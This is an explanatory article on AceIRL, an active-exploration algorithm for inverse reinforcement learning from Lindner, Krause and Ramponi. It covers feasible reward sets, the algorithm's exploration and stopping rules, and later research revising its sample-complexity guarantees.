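# AceIRL: active exploration for sample-efficient inverse reinforcement learning

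## What problem does AceIRL solve?

AceIRL (Active exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning) is an algorithm that explores an unfamiliar environment and collects an expert's advice along the way, to learn which goals would explain that advice. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi introduced it in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. It is a method for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which means inferring a reward function from the behaviour of an expert who is assumed to act optimally.

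Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, written by a designer, that scores every action in every situation. An algorithm then looks for the behaviour with the highest expected total score. Writing the reward function is often the hard part. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) observe in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that people tend to be much more comfortable demonstrating what they want than spelling it out. Inferring a reward also has an advantage over copying the expert's behaviour, because an agent can use the reward to plan again after the environment has changed.

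Most IRL algorithms start from a full description of how the environment responds to actions. AceIRL is given the list of states and actions, but it has to explore the environment to learn where the actions lead and what the expert would do.

### Rewards, policies and value

The setting is a Markov decision process without its reward function. It has a finite number S of states and A of actions, and P(s'|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'. Each episode begins in a fixed state s₀ and lasts H steps, where H is called the horizon. A reward function r assigns each state s, action a and step h a number r_h(s,a) between 0 and a maximum R_max. A policy π gives the probability π_h(a|s) of choosing action a in state s at step h, so it may be random and may change during the episode.

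The value V_h(s) of a policy is the total reward an agent can expect from step h to the end of the episode if it stands in s and follows the policy. The Q-function Q_h(s,a) is the same total for an agent that first takes action a, whatever the policy recommends, and follows the policy afterwards:

Q_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) V_{h+1}(s'), with V_{H+1} = 0.

The advantage of an action, Q_h(s,a) − V_h(s), is the gain from deviating from the policy once to take that action. A policy is optimal if no action has a positive advantage in any state at any step. This includes states the policy would never reach, which matters because AceIRL consults its expert in those states too.

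### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

If every reward is zero, all policies earn the same total and are therefore optimal, so the zero reward "explains" any expert. This is the most extreme case, but multiplying any reward function by a positive constant, or adding the same amount to every reward, also leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this problem degeneracy and treated it as a key issue of the field. They first characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, then used a heuristic to pick one, preferring rewards that separate the expert's policy as sharply as possible from worse ones. Later authors proposed other selection rules, such as maximum margin and maximum entropy.

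AceIRL belongs to a line of work that postpones choosing a single reward function and first estimates the feasible reward set, which contains all reward functions under which the expert policy is optimal in the given environment. A user can then apply any IRL algorithm to choose a reward function from the estimated set. The ambiguity about the reward remains, but it no longer complicates the question of how much data the learner needs.

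One can describe the set in two ways. The implicit description restates optimality: a reward function is feasible exactly when the actions the expert takes have advantage zero and the actions the expert never takes have advantage zero or less. If all of the latter are strictly negative and the expert is deterministic, always taking the same action in a given state and time step, the expert policy is the only optimal one. An expert who mixes two equally good actions leaves every other mix of the two optimal as well. The explicit description gives a recipe for building every member of the set:

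r_h(s,a) = −A_h(s,a)·1[expert never plays a] + V_h(s) − Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) V_{h+1}(s').

Here A_h(s,a) is any non-negative number, and the indicator 1[…] equals one if the expert never plays a in state s at step h and zero otherwise. The first term can therefore penalize only actions the expert rejects. The advantage of a rejected action, as defined above, is −A_h(s,a). The numbers V_h(s) can also be chosen freely, provided that V_{H+1} = 0 and r stays between 0 and R_max. They are the expert's values, and the last two terms make the reward for an action the expert takes equal to the average drop in value from s to the next state. Substituting the formula for r into the definition of Q cancels the sums over s' and leaves Q_h(s,a) equal to V_h(s) minus the penalty. The choice of V therefore shifts Q by the same amount for every action in a state and doesn't affect their ranking. Setting A and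 V to zero everywhere recovers the zero reward.

The lemma in the AceIRL paper gives the last term a plus sign, but the first line of its proof has a minus, and Metelli and colleagues (2023) restate the result with a minus. The example below shows how much the sign matters.

To use the recipe, the learner has to estimate both the expert policy, which affects only the penalty, and the transition probabilities, which affect only the final sum. Errors in either estimate distort the set, so even a learner that knows the expert policy perfectly still has to learn the transition probabilities.

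### A carrot and a treasure

Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with an agent at a junction of four paths, each leading to a different object. A human recommends one path. The human might well prefer the treasure to the carrot but still recommend the path to the carrot because the treasure is so hard to reach.

Suppose an episode has two steps. In the first, the agent goes left or right and gets no reward. Going left reaches a carrot with probability 0.9, and going right reaches a treasure with probability p. In the second step, the agent gets a reward of c for the carrot, t for the treasure, or 0 if it reached neither. The expert always goes left.

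Going left is worth 0.9c on average and going right is worth pt, so the prize values c and t are feasible when 0.9c ≥ pt. That means t ≤ 9c if p = 0.1, and t ≤ 1.8c if p = 0.5. A treasure worth five carrots is therefore consistent with the advice if p = 0.1 but not if p = 0.5.

The explicit recipe gives the same answer. At the second step the values are c, t and 0. The left choice gives zero reward, so V_1 = 0.9c. The right choice also gives zero reward, so A_1 = 0.9c − pt. Since A_1 cannot be negative, 0.9c ≥ pt. With the misprinted plus sign, the same steps give V_1 = −0.9c and A_1 = pt − 0.9c, so the lemma would require pt ≥ 0.9c, which is the condition for the expert to go right.

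A learner that does not know p, the probability that the right-hand path succeeds, needs to walk down that path often enough to estimate it, against the expert's advice. Asking the expert again at the junction would not help, because the answer would always be "left". If the learner guessed p = 0.1 when the truth was 0.5, it would keep the five-carrot treasure on its list, and an agent that planned with that reward in the real environment would go right.

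A learner that only had to match the expert at this junction could copy "left" without recovering rewards. Recovering them is most useful when someone will use them under other conditions. *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) tested this on a nine-cell grid with an obstacle in the middle, varying the chance that the obstacle blocked the agent. Copying the expert was a valid alternative to IRL as long as the obstacle behaved as it had during learning, but did worse the more the obstacle's behaviour changed.

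Even if the learner knew p exactly, a wedge of prize values would remain possible, including c = t = 0. Seeing the expert in a second environment would narrow this set. For example, an expert who goes left at p = 0.1 but right at p = 0.5 must value the treasure at between 1.8 and 9 carrots. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach and lets the learner choose the dynamics under which the expert demonstrates. AceIRL stays in one environment and aims to estimate the set of possible prize values there accurately, without resolving the ambiguity.

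### What earlier methods took for granted

Before AceIRL, most research on active IRL, in which the learner decides what to ask, was Bayesian. A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over reward functions and updates it after each answer. In *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009) let the learner query the expert at the states where the current distribution leaves the expert's action most uncertain. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this uncertainty is an imperfect guide, because it can arise simply from several actions being equally good. The larger limitation for AceIRL's purposes is that the 2009 method needs full knowledge of the transition probabilities.

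Lindner and colleagues describe this and several other Bayesian methods as lacking theoretical guarantees, but that isn't true of all earlier work on active IRL. Melo and Lopes (2013), whom their survey omits, proved a bound on sample complexity in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and believed it was the first for active IRL. Sample complexity is the number of samples that suffices, or is necessary, to reach accuracy ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Melo and Lopes's algorithm draws a finite set of candidate rewards, computes the best actions under each, and narrows the set with a version of binary search. Under suitable conditions, it converges exponentially fast in the number of samples. However, the algorithm needs to know the transition probabilities to compute the best actions, so the bound counts only questions to the expert and not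 the samples needed to learn about the environment. Later Bayesian work has also focused on choosing what to ask the expert. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the learner picks the initial state from which the expert gives each demonstration.

The direct predecessor of AceIRL is a 2021 paper by Metelli and colleagues, which Ramponi also co-wrote. It treats both the transition probabilities and the expert policy as unknown, explicitly describes the feasible set for problems without a fixed horizon, and bounds the error in the reward by a sum of two terms, one for each unknown. Metelli and colleagues used this to derive what they believed to be the first sample-complexity result for IRL with unknown dynamics, for a learner that samples all states and actions evenly. They also proposed TRAVEL (Transferable Reward Active IRL), which directs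 samples to the states and actions that matter most for the policies not yet ruled out. On a chain of six states with ten actions, TRAVEL reached near-optimal performance with less than half the samples that even sampling needed, though it looked slightly worse at the very start.

These results assume a generative model, which is a simulator that returns a sampled next state for any state and action the learner chooses, without the learner having to reach that state first. The paper also assumes that the learner can query the expert in any state, that the expert is deterministic, and that the learner will use the reward in a second, fully known target environment. The transfer only makes sense if every reward that is feasible in the first environment is also feasible in the second. The carrot example meets this condition when p falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the expert still goes left, because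 t ≤ 1.8c implies t ≤ 9c, but the condition can fail when p rises. AceIRL avoids this requirement by using the reward in the environment where it explored, but the learner then never gets a fully known environment to plan in.

### Exploring without a generative model

AceIRL addresses episode-based interaction, which Metelli and colleagues named as a direction for future work. A learner with a generative model can sample what happens at the far end of the treasure path a thousand times in a row, but a learner without one has to get there first. If p = 0.1, a single visit takes ten episodes on average. If the path had five stages and the agent passed each with probability one half, it would take thirty-two. The learner must therefore choose whole policies, which determine where it is likely to end up, while its model of the environment is still poor.

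A state that is hard for the learner to reach is hard for any policy to reach, so an error in its reward has little effect. If no policy reaches a state at a given step in more than one episode in a thousand, an error in the reward there changes the expected total reward by at most a thousandth of that error. Lindner and colleagues therefore judge the recovered rewards by how well the resulting policies perform from the initial state, and do not require the rewards to be accurate everywhere. Later research revisits this choice.

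AceIRL interacts with the environment in episodes of H steps, each starting in s₀. At every step it observes its current state and one action drawn from the expert policy for that state and time step. It then takes its own action, which may differ from the expert's, and observes the next state. It never observes a reward, and it cannot jump to a state of its choosing or query a state it has not reached. Each step counts as one sample, so an episode yields H samples.

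This is a weaker form of access than a generative model, but it still requires a lot from the expert. Recordings of an expert would not be enough, because they contain only the states the expert visits, and AceIRL may need advice in states the expert would never reach. The expert has to be available at every step and give correct advice even in those states. A human expert would answer H questions per episode. Villin and colleagues call interaction with the expert the main practical bottleneck in active IRL, and AceIRL does not reduce it separately from the number of environment steps, since it queries the expert at every step.

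The expert may also act at random, which makes its policy harder to estimate. One answer per state and time step reveals a deterministic expert's policy there, but with a random expert, an action that has not yet come up may simply be rare. This matters because the explicit recipe depends on whether the expert ever plays an action, not on how often. The learner also has to keep separate counts of its own actions and where they led, and of the expert's answers. The AceIRL paper's formula for the estimated expert policy uses a single count for both, which, read literally, would measure the learner's own behavior. Metelli and colleagues (2023) define the two counts separately, as the method requires.

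## How does AceIRL choose where to explore?

In each round, AceIRL computes an exploration policy, follows it for N_E episodes, and updates its estimates of the environment and the expert. The user sets N_E, the batch size. Choosing where to explore in the next batch requires measuring how uncertain each reward still is and how much that uncertainty matters for the choice of policy.

### From counts to reward uncertainty

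The estimated transition probability P̂(s'|s,a) is the fraction of times the learner moved to s' after taking action a in state s. It pools all time steps because the transition probabilities are the same at each step. The estimated expert policy π̂ᴱ_h(a|s) is the fraction of the expert's answers in state s at step h that recommended a. The learner gets one answer every time it visits s, so it has at least as many answers about a state as observations of any single action there.

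Theorem 5 of Lindner and colleagues converts errors in these fractions into errors in the reward. For every reward function r that is feasible in the true problem, there is a reward function r̂ that is feasible in the estimated problem and satisfies

|r_h(s,a) − r̂_h(s,a)| ≤ A_h(s,a)·|πᴱ_h(a|s) − π̂ᴱ_h(a|s)| + Σ_{s'} V_{h+1}(s')·|P(s'|s,a) − P̂(s'|s,a)|.

The proof applies the explicit recipe for feasible rewards twice with the same A and V, once with the true expert and transitions and once with the estimates. V_h(s) cancels, leaving a policy part and a transition part. In the carrot example, a learner that estimates the chance of reaching the treasure at 0.1 when the true chance is 0.5 gets a transition part of 0.4t, so its reward for setting off to the right may be wrong by 40% of the treasure's value. Later research found that r̂ can also fall outside the permitted range from 0 to R_max.

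The policy part is reliable only for a deterministic expert, because the recipe depends on whether the expert ever plays an action, while the bound depends on how often. For example, with one state, one step, two actions and R_max = 1, rewards of 1 and 0 are feasible if the expert always plays the first action. If the expert plays the second action one time in a hundred, the two rewards must be equal, so at least one has to change by 0.5 or more, but the bound allows a change of only 0.01. Lindner and colleagues tested AceIRL in simulations with a deterministic expert, which avoids this problem.

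The next step replaces the unknown errors with something the learner can compute. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of n independent observations is likely to stray from its expectation. Applied to both parts, it gives the reward uncertainty

C_h(s,a) = (H − h)·R_max·min(1, 2√(2ℓ/n)), with ℓ = log(24SAHn²/δ).

Here n is the number of times the learner has taken action a in state s at step h, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. In AceIRL's formulas, steps run from 0 to H − 1, so H − h is the number of steps left, including the current one. The width depends on H − h because an error in the transition estimate can affect the estimate of all later rewards. The width is conservative for transitions, since P̂ uses visits from all time steps and n counts only those at step h.

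These widths shrink slowly. Four Paths, a simulated version of the junction, has a central state and four corridors of ten states each, so S = 41, with A = 4 and H = 20. With δ = 0.1, C stays at its maximum until a triple of state, action and step has about 193 visits. It is still about 0.47 of the maximum at 1,000 visits, and 0.16 at 10,000. The maximum is also very loose early in the episode. At step 0 it is 20·R_max, although two rewards between 0 and R_max can differ by at most R_max, and C falls below R_max only after about 118,000 visits. C is therefore more useful for ranking triples by how well the learner knows them than for estimating the size of the error.

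### AceIRL Greedy

A large C in a state the agent can hardly reach does little harm, so the algorithm also has to account for where actions lead. It does this with a recursive error bound E, which starts from zero at the end of the episode and works backwards:

E_h(s,a) = min((H − h)·R_max, C_h(s,a) + Σ_{s'} P̂(s'|s,a)·max_{a'} E_{h+1}(s',a')).

Suppose in the two-step carrot example that C is 0.3 for going left and 0.6 for going right. In the second step, C is 0.2 at the carrot, 1 at the treasure and 0.3 if the agent has found neither. If the learner estimates a 0.9 chance of reaching the carrot by going left and a 0.1 chance of reaching the treasure by going right, then E is 0.3 + 0.9·0.2 + 0.1·0.3 = 0.51 for going left and 0.6 + 0.1·1 + 0.9·0.3 = 0.97 for going right. The treasure adds only 0.1 to E for going right because the agent is unlikely to reach it.

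AceIRL Greedy, the simple version of the algorithm, takes the action with the largest E in every state, so here it goes right. Apart from the cap at (H − h)·R_max, this is ordinary reinforcement learning in the estimated environment with C as the reward, and any standard solver can compute the policy. It stops when

4·max_a E_0(s₀,a) ≤ ε.

The factor of four comes from comparing the best policy for the true reward with the policy the learner would choose. Evaluating a policy in the estimated environment instead of the true one changes its value by at most E, and using the inferred reward instead of the true one changes it by at most another E. Both changes apply to both policies, so the total is at most 4E. There is no further loss because the learner chooses the best policy for the inferred reward in the estimated environment.

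Since the rule is based only on the initial state, it doesn't cover states that the agent can barely reach. The NeurIPS version of the paper nevertheless defined success as accuracy in every state and at every step. Lindner's doctoral dissertation, *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), includes a chapter on AceIRL and restates the requirement for the initial state only, which fits the rule.

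The rule also requires a very large number of samples. In Four Paths with R_max = 1 and ε = 1 (a twentieth of the largest possible total reward), C has to fall to 0.25 for each of the four first actions, which takes about 2.2 million visits per action. In their simulations of Four Paths, Lindner and colleagues report results only up to 100,000 samples, or 5,000 episodes.

### The debt to reward-free UCRL

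The recursion, the greedy choice and the form of the stopping rule come from reward-free exploration, in which a learner explores an environment well enough to plan for any reward function it is given afterwards. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) introduced an algorithm for this, reward-free UCRL, and recognised it as a variant of one Fiechter published in 1994 for a different purpose. Reward-free UCRL can stop when the error bound at the initial state falls to ε/2, rather than the ε/4 that AceIRL Greedy needs, because it will be given the reward and can only make errors about the transitions.

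The two algorithms differ in how they allow for chance. In place of ℓ, Kaufmann and colleagues use

β = log(2SAH/δ) + (S − 1)·log(e(1 + n/(S − 1))),

which grows roughly in proportion to the number of states. The extra term makes their bound hold for the whole distribution over next states, and therefore for every value function at once. AceIRL's proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to one fixed value function, although the feasible set contains infinitely many reward functions with different values. The proof later applies the same bound to E, which depends on the data. Substituting β for ℓ in the formula for C would raise the 193 visits in Four Paths to about 1,600.

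AceIRL uses an exploration bonus proportional to 1/√n. For reward-free exploration, Ménard and colleagues replaced a bonus of this form with one proportional to 1/n in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which reduced the number of samples by a factor of H.

As in reward-free UCRL, exploration in AceIRL Greedy doesn't depend on what the expert recommends. C depends only on how often the learner has tried an action, so the algorithm would explore in the same way if the expert always said "right" instead of "left". The expert's answers affect only the rewards it infers at the end. In the full algorithm, the answers also influence where it explores, and it plans for the whole batch instead of a single episode.

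### Planning for a whole batch

AceIRL Greedy explores where uncertainty is currently large. This works reasonably well if it updates its policy after every episode. But if it runs N_E = 200 episodes between updates, all 200 may explore the same region, even though the later ones provide much less information than the first.

The full AceIRL instead predicts what C will be after the batch. For a candidate exploration policy π, it uses the estimated environment to work out the probability that an episode visits a given triple. Multiplying this by N_E gives the expected number of new visits n̂_π, and the predicted width is

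Ĉ_h(s,a) = (H − h)·R_max·min(1, 2√(2ℓ/(n + n̂_π))).

In Four Paths, a hundred more visits would cut the predicted width from 0.98 to 0.80 of the maximum for a triple that already has 200 visits, but only from 0.34 to 0.33 for one that has 2,000. A planner that takes this into account spreads a batch over several poorly known places, so its policy is often random. The prediction depends on the accuracy of P̂, so it can be badly off in early rounds.

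### Plausibly optimal policies

The other change is to use the expert's answers. AceIRL Greedy tries to reduce its uncertainty about every policy, including those that are clearly bad under any reasonable interpretation of those answers. The full algorithm focuses on plausibly optimal policies. After each round k, it runs an IRL algorithm to infer a reward r̂_k, and keeps the policies whose value from the initial state s₀ is within 10ε_k of the best value under r̂_k in the estimated environment. Here ε_k is the largest uncertainty at s₀ among policies still in the set, so the set shrinks as ε_k decreases.

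The algorithm starts with ε₀ = H/10, which makes the margin 10ε₀ equal to H. If R_max = 1, no policy can fall short of the best by more than H, so the set initially contains all policies. With larger rewards, ε₀ would have to grow in proportion. The factor of ten comes from the proof, which compares a discarded policy with the current best one. The value of each can shift by up to 4ε_k when the inferred reward changes, and by up to another ε_k because of errors in the estimated environment, so a policy that trails by more than 10ε_k cannot catch up.

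However, this argument needs the inferred rewards to stay close to each other and to the true one. Lindner and colleagues state that any feasible reward in the true problem lies within C of any feasible reward in the estimated problem. That cannot be right, because the zero reward and a reward for reaching the carrot are both feasible, and more data won't reduce the difference between them. Theorem 5 matches each reward with one close reward, not with every feasible one. Suppose the carrot is worth 0.1, the treasure 0.9 and the chance of reaching the treasure is 0.1. Going left and going right are then equally good, at 0.09 each. If the IRL algorithm instead infers that the treasure is worth nothing, which is also feasible, going right appears to lose 0.09 and drops out of the set once ε_k is below 0.009. The set is best understood as the policies that are nearly optimal for the currently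 inferred reward, so it depends on how the IRL algorithm picks that reward.

AceIRL can use any IRL algorithm that returns a reward from the estimated feasible set. Lindner and colleagues used maximum entropy IRL, which fits this condition imperfectly. It assumes an expert who maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, as Villin and colleagues formalise it. If such an expert goes left nine times in ten, left must be somewhat better than right, but under AceIRL's definition of feasibility the two must be equally good because the expert sometimes goes right. The conflict is less severe for the deterministic experts in the simulations.

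Separate evidence supports concentrating on good policies. Lindner's dissertation applies the same principle in Information Directed Reward Learning, a method that chooses which questions about rewards to ask a human. In three small test environments, the method found better policies with fewer questions than the alternatives, even though its reward model was usually less accurate across the whole environment.

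### Turning the choice into a convex program

Together, the two changes turn the choice of exploration policy into a min-max problem. AceIRL looks for the exploration policy that minimises the uncertainty remaining after the batch, measured for the plausibly optimal policy that would then be most uncertain. Trying all pairs of policies is impossible. The backward recursion for E no longer suffices either, because whether a policy is plausible depends on its total value, not on its action in any one state.

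The solution begins by describing a policy by its visitation frequencies, where μ_h(s,a) is the probability that an episode is in state s and takes action a at step h. These frequencies must be non-negative, put all the initial probability on s₀, and balance, so that the probability of arriving in a state equals the probability of acting there. These conditions are all linear in μ. The policy's value, which is the sum of μ_h(s,a)·r̂_h(s,a) over all states, actions and steps, is also linear in μ, so the requirement that it be within 10ε of the best is linear too.

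Now fix the exploration policy. The predicted widths Ĉ become constants, and finding the most uncertain plausible policy is a linear program. Every linear program of this kind has a dual, a minimisation problem with the same optimal value. Replacing the inner maximum with its dual turns the min-max problem into a single minimisation, in which the algorithm chooses the exploration frequencies μ, a number y_h(s) for each state and step, and a weight λ ≥ 0:

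minimise y_0(s₀) − λ(V* − 10ε_{k−1})

subject to y_h(s) ≥ Ĉ_h(s,a) + λ·r̂_h(s,a) + Σ_{s'} P̂(s'|s,a)·y_{h+1}(s'), with y_H = 0.

V* is the best value under the inferred reward r̂ in the estimated environment. The constraint has the same form as the recursion for E, with y acting as a value function for uncertainty. The program adds some inferred reward, weighted by λ, to the uncertainty, so that uncertainty only a poor policy would encounter counts for less.

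The program is convex because Ĉ falls at a decreasing rate as expected visits increase. Capping Ĉ at 1 would break this convexity by adding a flat stretch before the drop, so the implementation omits the cap. In Four Paths, the cap would also make all triples with fewer than 193 visits look equally uncertain, so the planner would have no basis for preferring one it has never tried to one it has tried a hundred times. Kaufmann and colleagues likewise found that reward-free UCRL explored better in simulations when they removed the cap from their error bound.

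Once a solver has found μ, the exploration policy takes action a in state s at step h with probability μ_h(s,a) / Σ_a' μ_h(s,a'), where the sum is over all actions a'. The learner follows this policy for N_E episodes, updates its counts, runs the IRL algorithm again and solves a new program. It stops when ε_k ≤ ε/4, the same rule as for AceIRL Greedy but restricted to plausibly optimal policies.

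Solving the convex program takes far more computation than the greedy version, which needs one backward pass through the estimated environment. For Four Paths, the program has about 4,100 variables, and the number grows with S·A·H. With a larger N_E, the learner solves fewer programs but follows outdated plans for longer. Lindner and colleagues' goals for future work include an efficient algorithm that avoids convex optimisation and an extension to continuous states and actions.

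The program also works for reward-free exploration, without the inferred reward. Setting λ to zero removes the restriction to plausibly optimal policies, so the planner reduces the predicted uncertainty about all policies. Lindner and colleagues call this variant Ace-RF and intend it for settings where updating the policy after every episode, as reward-free UCRL does, is impractical or impossible. Lindner compared the two methods on Double Chain, a row of 31 states in which the agent starts in the middle and moves the wrong way with probability 0.1, using batches of 1,000 to 4,000 episodes. Ace-RF did significantly better with the larger batches. With 4,000 episodes of 20 steps per batch, a run of a million samples uses only about a dozen policies, so a greedy learner that sends a whole batch towards one end of the chain has few chances to correct itself.

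## How has later research on feasible rewards revised AceIRL's results?

Lindner and colleagues derived an upper bound on the number of samples AceIRL needs to reach accuracy ε. For rewards of at most 1, it is about H⁵SA/ε², ignoring constants and logarithms, so it grows linearly with the number of states S. Later researchers have questioned both this linear dependence and the definition of accuracy behind the bound.

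### Accuracy for all rewards at once

In 2023, Metelli and colleagues proposed measuring the error of an estimated feasible set by its Hausdorff distance from the true set. For each reward in either set, one finds the closest reward in the other. The largest of these distances is the error:

max{ sup_{r∈R} inf_{r̂∈R̂} d(r, r̂), sup_{r̂∈R̂} inf_{r∈R} d(r, r̂) }.

Here R is the true set, R̂ is the estimated set, and d(r, r̂) is the largest difference between the reward functions r and r̂ in any state, action and step. The error is large if the estimate misses a feasible reward or includes one that is far from feasible.

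Metelli and colleagues proved that keeping this error below ε requires on the order of H³SA(log(1/δ) + S)/ε² samples in the worst case, even if the learner has a generative model and knows the expert policy. The bound has one fewer factor of H if the transition probabilities are the same at every step, as they are for AceIRL. Because of the S inside the brackets, the number of samples grows with S².

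This extra S comes from a family of hard problems in which the expert's action leads to many states with equal probability. Every other action makes half of those states slightly more likely and the other half slightly less likely. A reward that is higher in the likelier half could make such an action better than the expert's, so the learner has to identify that half. The number of possible halves grows exponentially with the number of states.

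AceIRL's proof avoids the extra factor by using Hoeffding's inequality, which covers one value function fixed in advance. Suppose an action leads to each of 100 states with probability 0.01, and the learner tries it 10,000 times. If a fixed value function assigns 1 to half of the states and 0 to the rest, the estimated average value is typically off by about 0.005, because overcounts in some states cancel undercounts in others. But if someone chooses the value function after seeing the data and assigns 1 to exactly the states that came up too often, the errors no longer cancel and the estimate is off by about 0.04. Reducing that error to 0.005 takes about 64 times as many samples, a multiple that grows in proportion to the number of next states.

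With H = 20 and S = 80,000, the H⁵SA in AceIRL's bound is a tenth of the H²S²A in the lower bound. In Four Paths, where H is also 20 but S is 41, it is about 195 times as large. The smaller value in the first case does not directly contradict the lower bound, because the two bounds apply to different errors. The lower bound is for learners that must estimate every reward accurately in every state, whereas AceIRL is judged by how well policies perform from the initial state. Metelli and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion is unsuitable without a generative model, since some states may be almost unreachable. They suggest weighting errors by how often a policy can reach each state, and expect the lower bound to carry over to this weighted criterion.

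They also analysed a simple method that samples every state, action and step equally often, and found that it matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. So with a generative model, choosing cleverly where to sample can hardly improve the worst case. Active exploration can still help on easier problems, or when the learner has to travel to a state before sampling it.

Restricting the form of the reward can make the feasible set much harder to estimate. Suppose the expert's action leads to the better of two states with probability just above one half, while the alternative does so with probability exactly one half. If the learner estimates the first probability as just below one half, it can still explain the expert's choice by adding a tiny reward for that action. But if rewards may depend only on the state, the learner has to conclude that the better state is worth no more than the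 other. The error in the reward then stays large however small the error in the probability is.

### Which rewards does the guarantee cover?

Metelli and colleagues raised two objections to AceIRL's guarantee. The first is that the recovered reward may fall outside the permitted range. In the carrot example, suppose both prizes are worth 1, the maximum, and the true chance of reaching the treasure is 0.5. The expert's value V is 0.9 and going right is worth 0.5, so the penalty A is 0.4 and the recipe gives a reward of −0.4 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 0 for setting off to the right. If the learner overestimates the chance as 0.6, the same A and V give −0.4 + 0.9 − 0.6 = −0.1, which is below the minimum of 0.

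This is easy to fix. If e is the largest error in the reward, dividing all rewards by 1 + e returns them to the range from −1 to 1 that Metelli and colleagues use. For AceIRL's range from 0 to 1, adding e to every reward and then dividing by 1 + 2e works. Neither change affects which policies are optimal, and the error at most doubles, so the fix changes AceIRL's results by only a constant factor.

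The second objection is more serious. Metelli and colleagues read the guarantee as covering only a reference pair, one reward from the true set and one from the estimated set, each of which must have a close match in the other set. On this reading, a bound with a single factor of S is plausible, but it doesn't cover the worst reward a user might pick from the estimated set.

Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, read the same guarantee as covering every feasible reward, which brings back the extra factor of S. They therefore restate AceIRL's bound as

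Õ(H⁴S²A/ε² + H²SAη/ε) episodes,

where Õ hides logarithms. The published bound was H⁴SA/ε² episodes, so for Four Paths the correction multiplies the main term by 41.

The second term reflects the difficulty of learning from an expert who acts at random. If the expert takes some action only one time in a hundred, the learner needs about a hundred answers in that state to see it once, and η is 100. The term disappears if the expert instead says whether the learner's action is one the expert might take.

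### A stricter test of the recovered rewards

Zhao and colleagues also object to how AceIRL measures error. The measure matches each reward in one set with the most suitable reward in the other, then compares the resulting optimal policies. It uses the estimated environment to compute the policies for rewards in the estimated set. Zhao and colleagues prove that this error is zero whenever the learner's estimate of the expert policy is correct, however wrong its estimated transition probabilities are. This is because, for a given A and V, the optimal policies are those that avoid every rejected action with a positive penalty, whatever the transition probabilities are.

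In their example, every action leads to state 1 in the true environment and to state 2 in the estimated one. The expert always plays the same action, all penalties are zero, and V is 1 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere. With two steps and a start in state 1, the recipe gives rewards of 0 and then 1 for the true problem, and 1 at both steps for the estimated problem. Under AceIRL's measure, the distance between the problems is 0, because every policy is optimal in both. Zhao and colleagues compare rewards built from the same A and V by the total a policy would earn from each in the true environment. These totals are 1 and 2, so the distance is 1.

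This difference is harmless because all policies earn the same total, but the problem can matter in the carrot example. There, a learner that underestimates the chance of reaching the treasure may infer a reward that would send an agent right in the real environment. If the learner plans with that reward in its own model, however, it goes left like the expert, so the error AceIRL measures is zero. The guarantee therefore covers rewards used together with the learned model, and doesn't ensure that they are safe to use elsewhere. In practice, AceIRL does more than this criterion requires, because its stopping rule also depends on how well the learner knows the transitions.

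Zhao and colleagues' algorithm, Reward Learning with Exploration (RLE), meets their stricter criterion. It first uses reward-free exploration to find a mix of policies that covers the reachable parts of the environment, then collects data with that mix. It then applies the explicit recipe and subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each reward, so that with high probability no estimate exceeds the true reward for the same A and V. This keeps an agent from pursuing rewards that look high only because of estimation error. For example, if the learner has rarely tried the path to the treasure, it subtracts a lot from the reward for setting off in that direction.

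RLE needs about as many episodes as AceIRL does under its corrected bound. If the user cares about only a finite number of combinations of A and V, the logarithm of that number (about 7 for a thousand combinations) can replace the extra factor of S.

However, the theorem requires ε ≤ H⁻⁹(SA)⁻⁶, so that the initial exploration takes few episodes compared with the rest. For Four Paths, ε must be at most about 10⁻²⁵, which requires some 10⁵⁹ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The result describes how the number of episodes grows as ε approaches zero, but it is little guide to how RLE would perform at any practical accuracy. Zhao and colleagues also proved a lower bound of order H³SA·min(S, A)/ε² episodes. When there are more states than actions, as in Four Paths, the upper and lower bounds differ in their dependence on S as well as by a factor of H.

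### From feasible or not to degrees of compatibility

Even a corrected bound is of little use if the environment has millions of states. Ordinary reinforcement learning can sometimes avoid this problem by assuming a linear Markov decision process, in which transition probabilities and rewards are linear combinations of d known features. The number of samples needed can then depend on d instead of the number of states, S.

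Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, proved that under this assumption, the number of expert samples needed to learn the feasible set still grows at least in proportion to S, even if the expert is deterministic and the learner can query any state. The dependence on S disappears if the learner already knows the expert's policy, so the obstacle is learning that policy, and a better exploration strategy would not remove it. Any extension of AceIRL to continuous states would face this obstacle if it kept the feasible set as its target.

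Lazzati and colleagues propose replacing the yes-or-no question of feasibility with a score. For a reward r, they take the best total any policy can expect and subtract the expert's expected total:

incompatibility(r) = J*(r) − J^E(r).

The score measures how far the expert's choice falls short of the best one under a given reward function, so feasible rewards score zero. In one example, an expert chooses between a muffin worth 1, a cake worth 0.99 and a soup worth −1, and always eats the muffin. A reward function that swaps the values of the muffin and the cake is almost right and scores 0.01. One that gives the soup 1 and the other two −1 scores 2. The feasible set excludes both reward functions and doesn't distinguish the small error from the large one.

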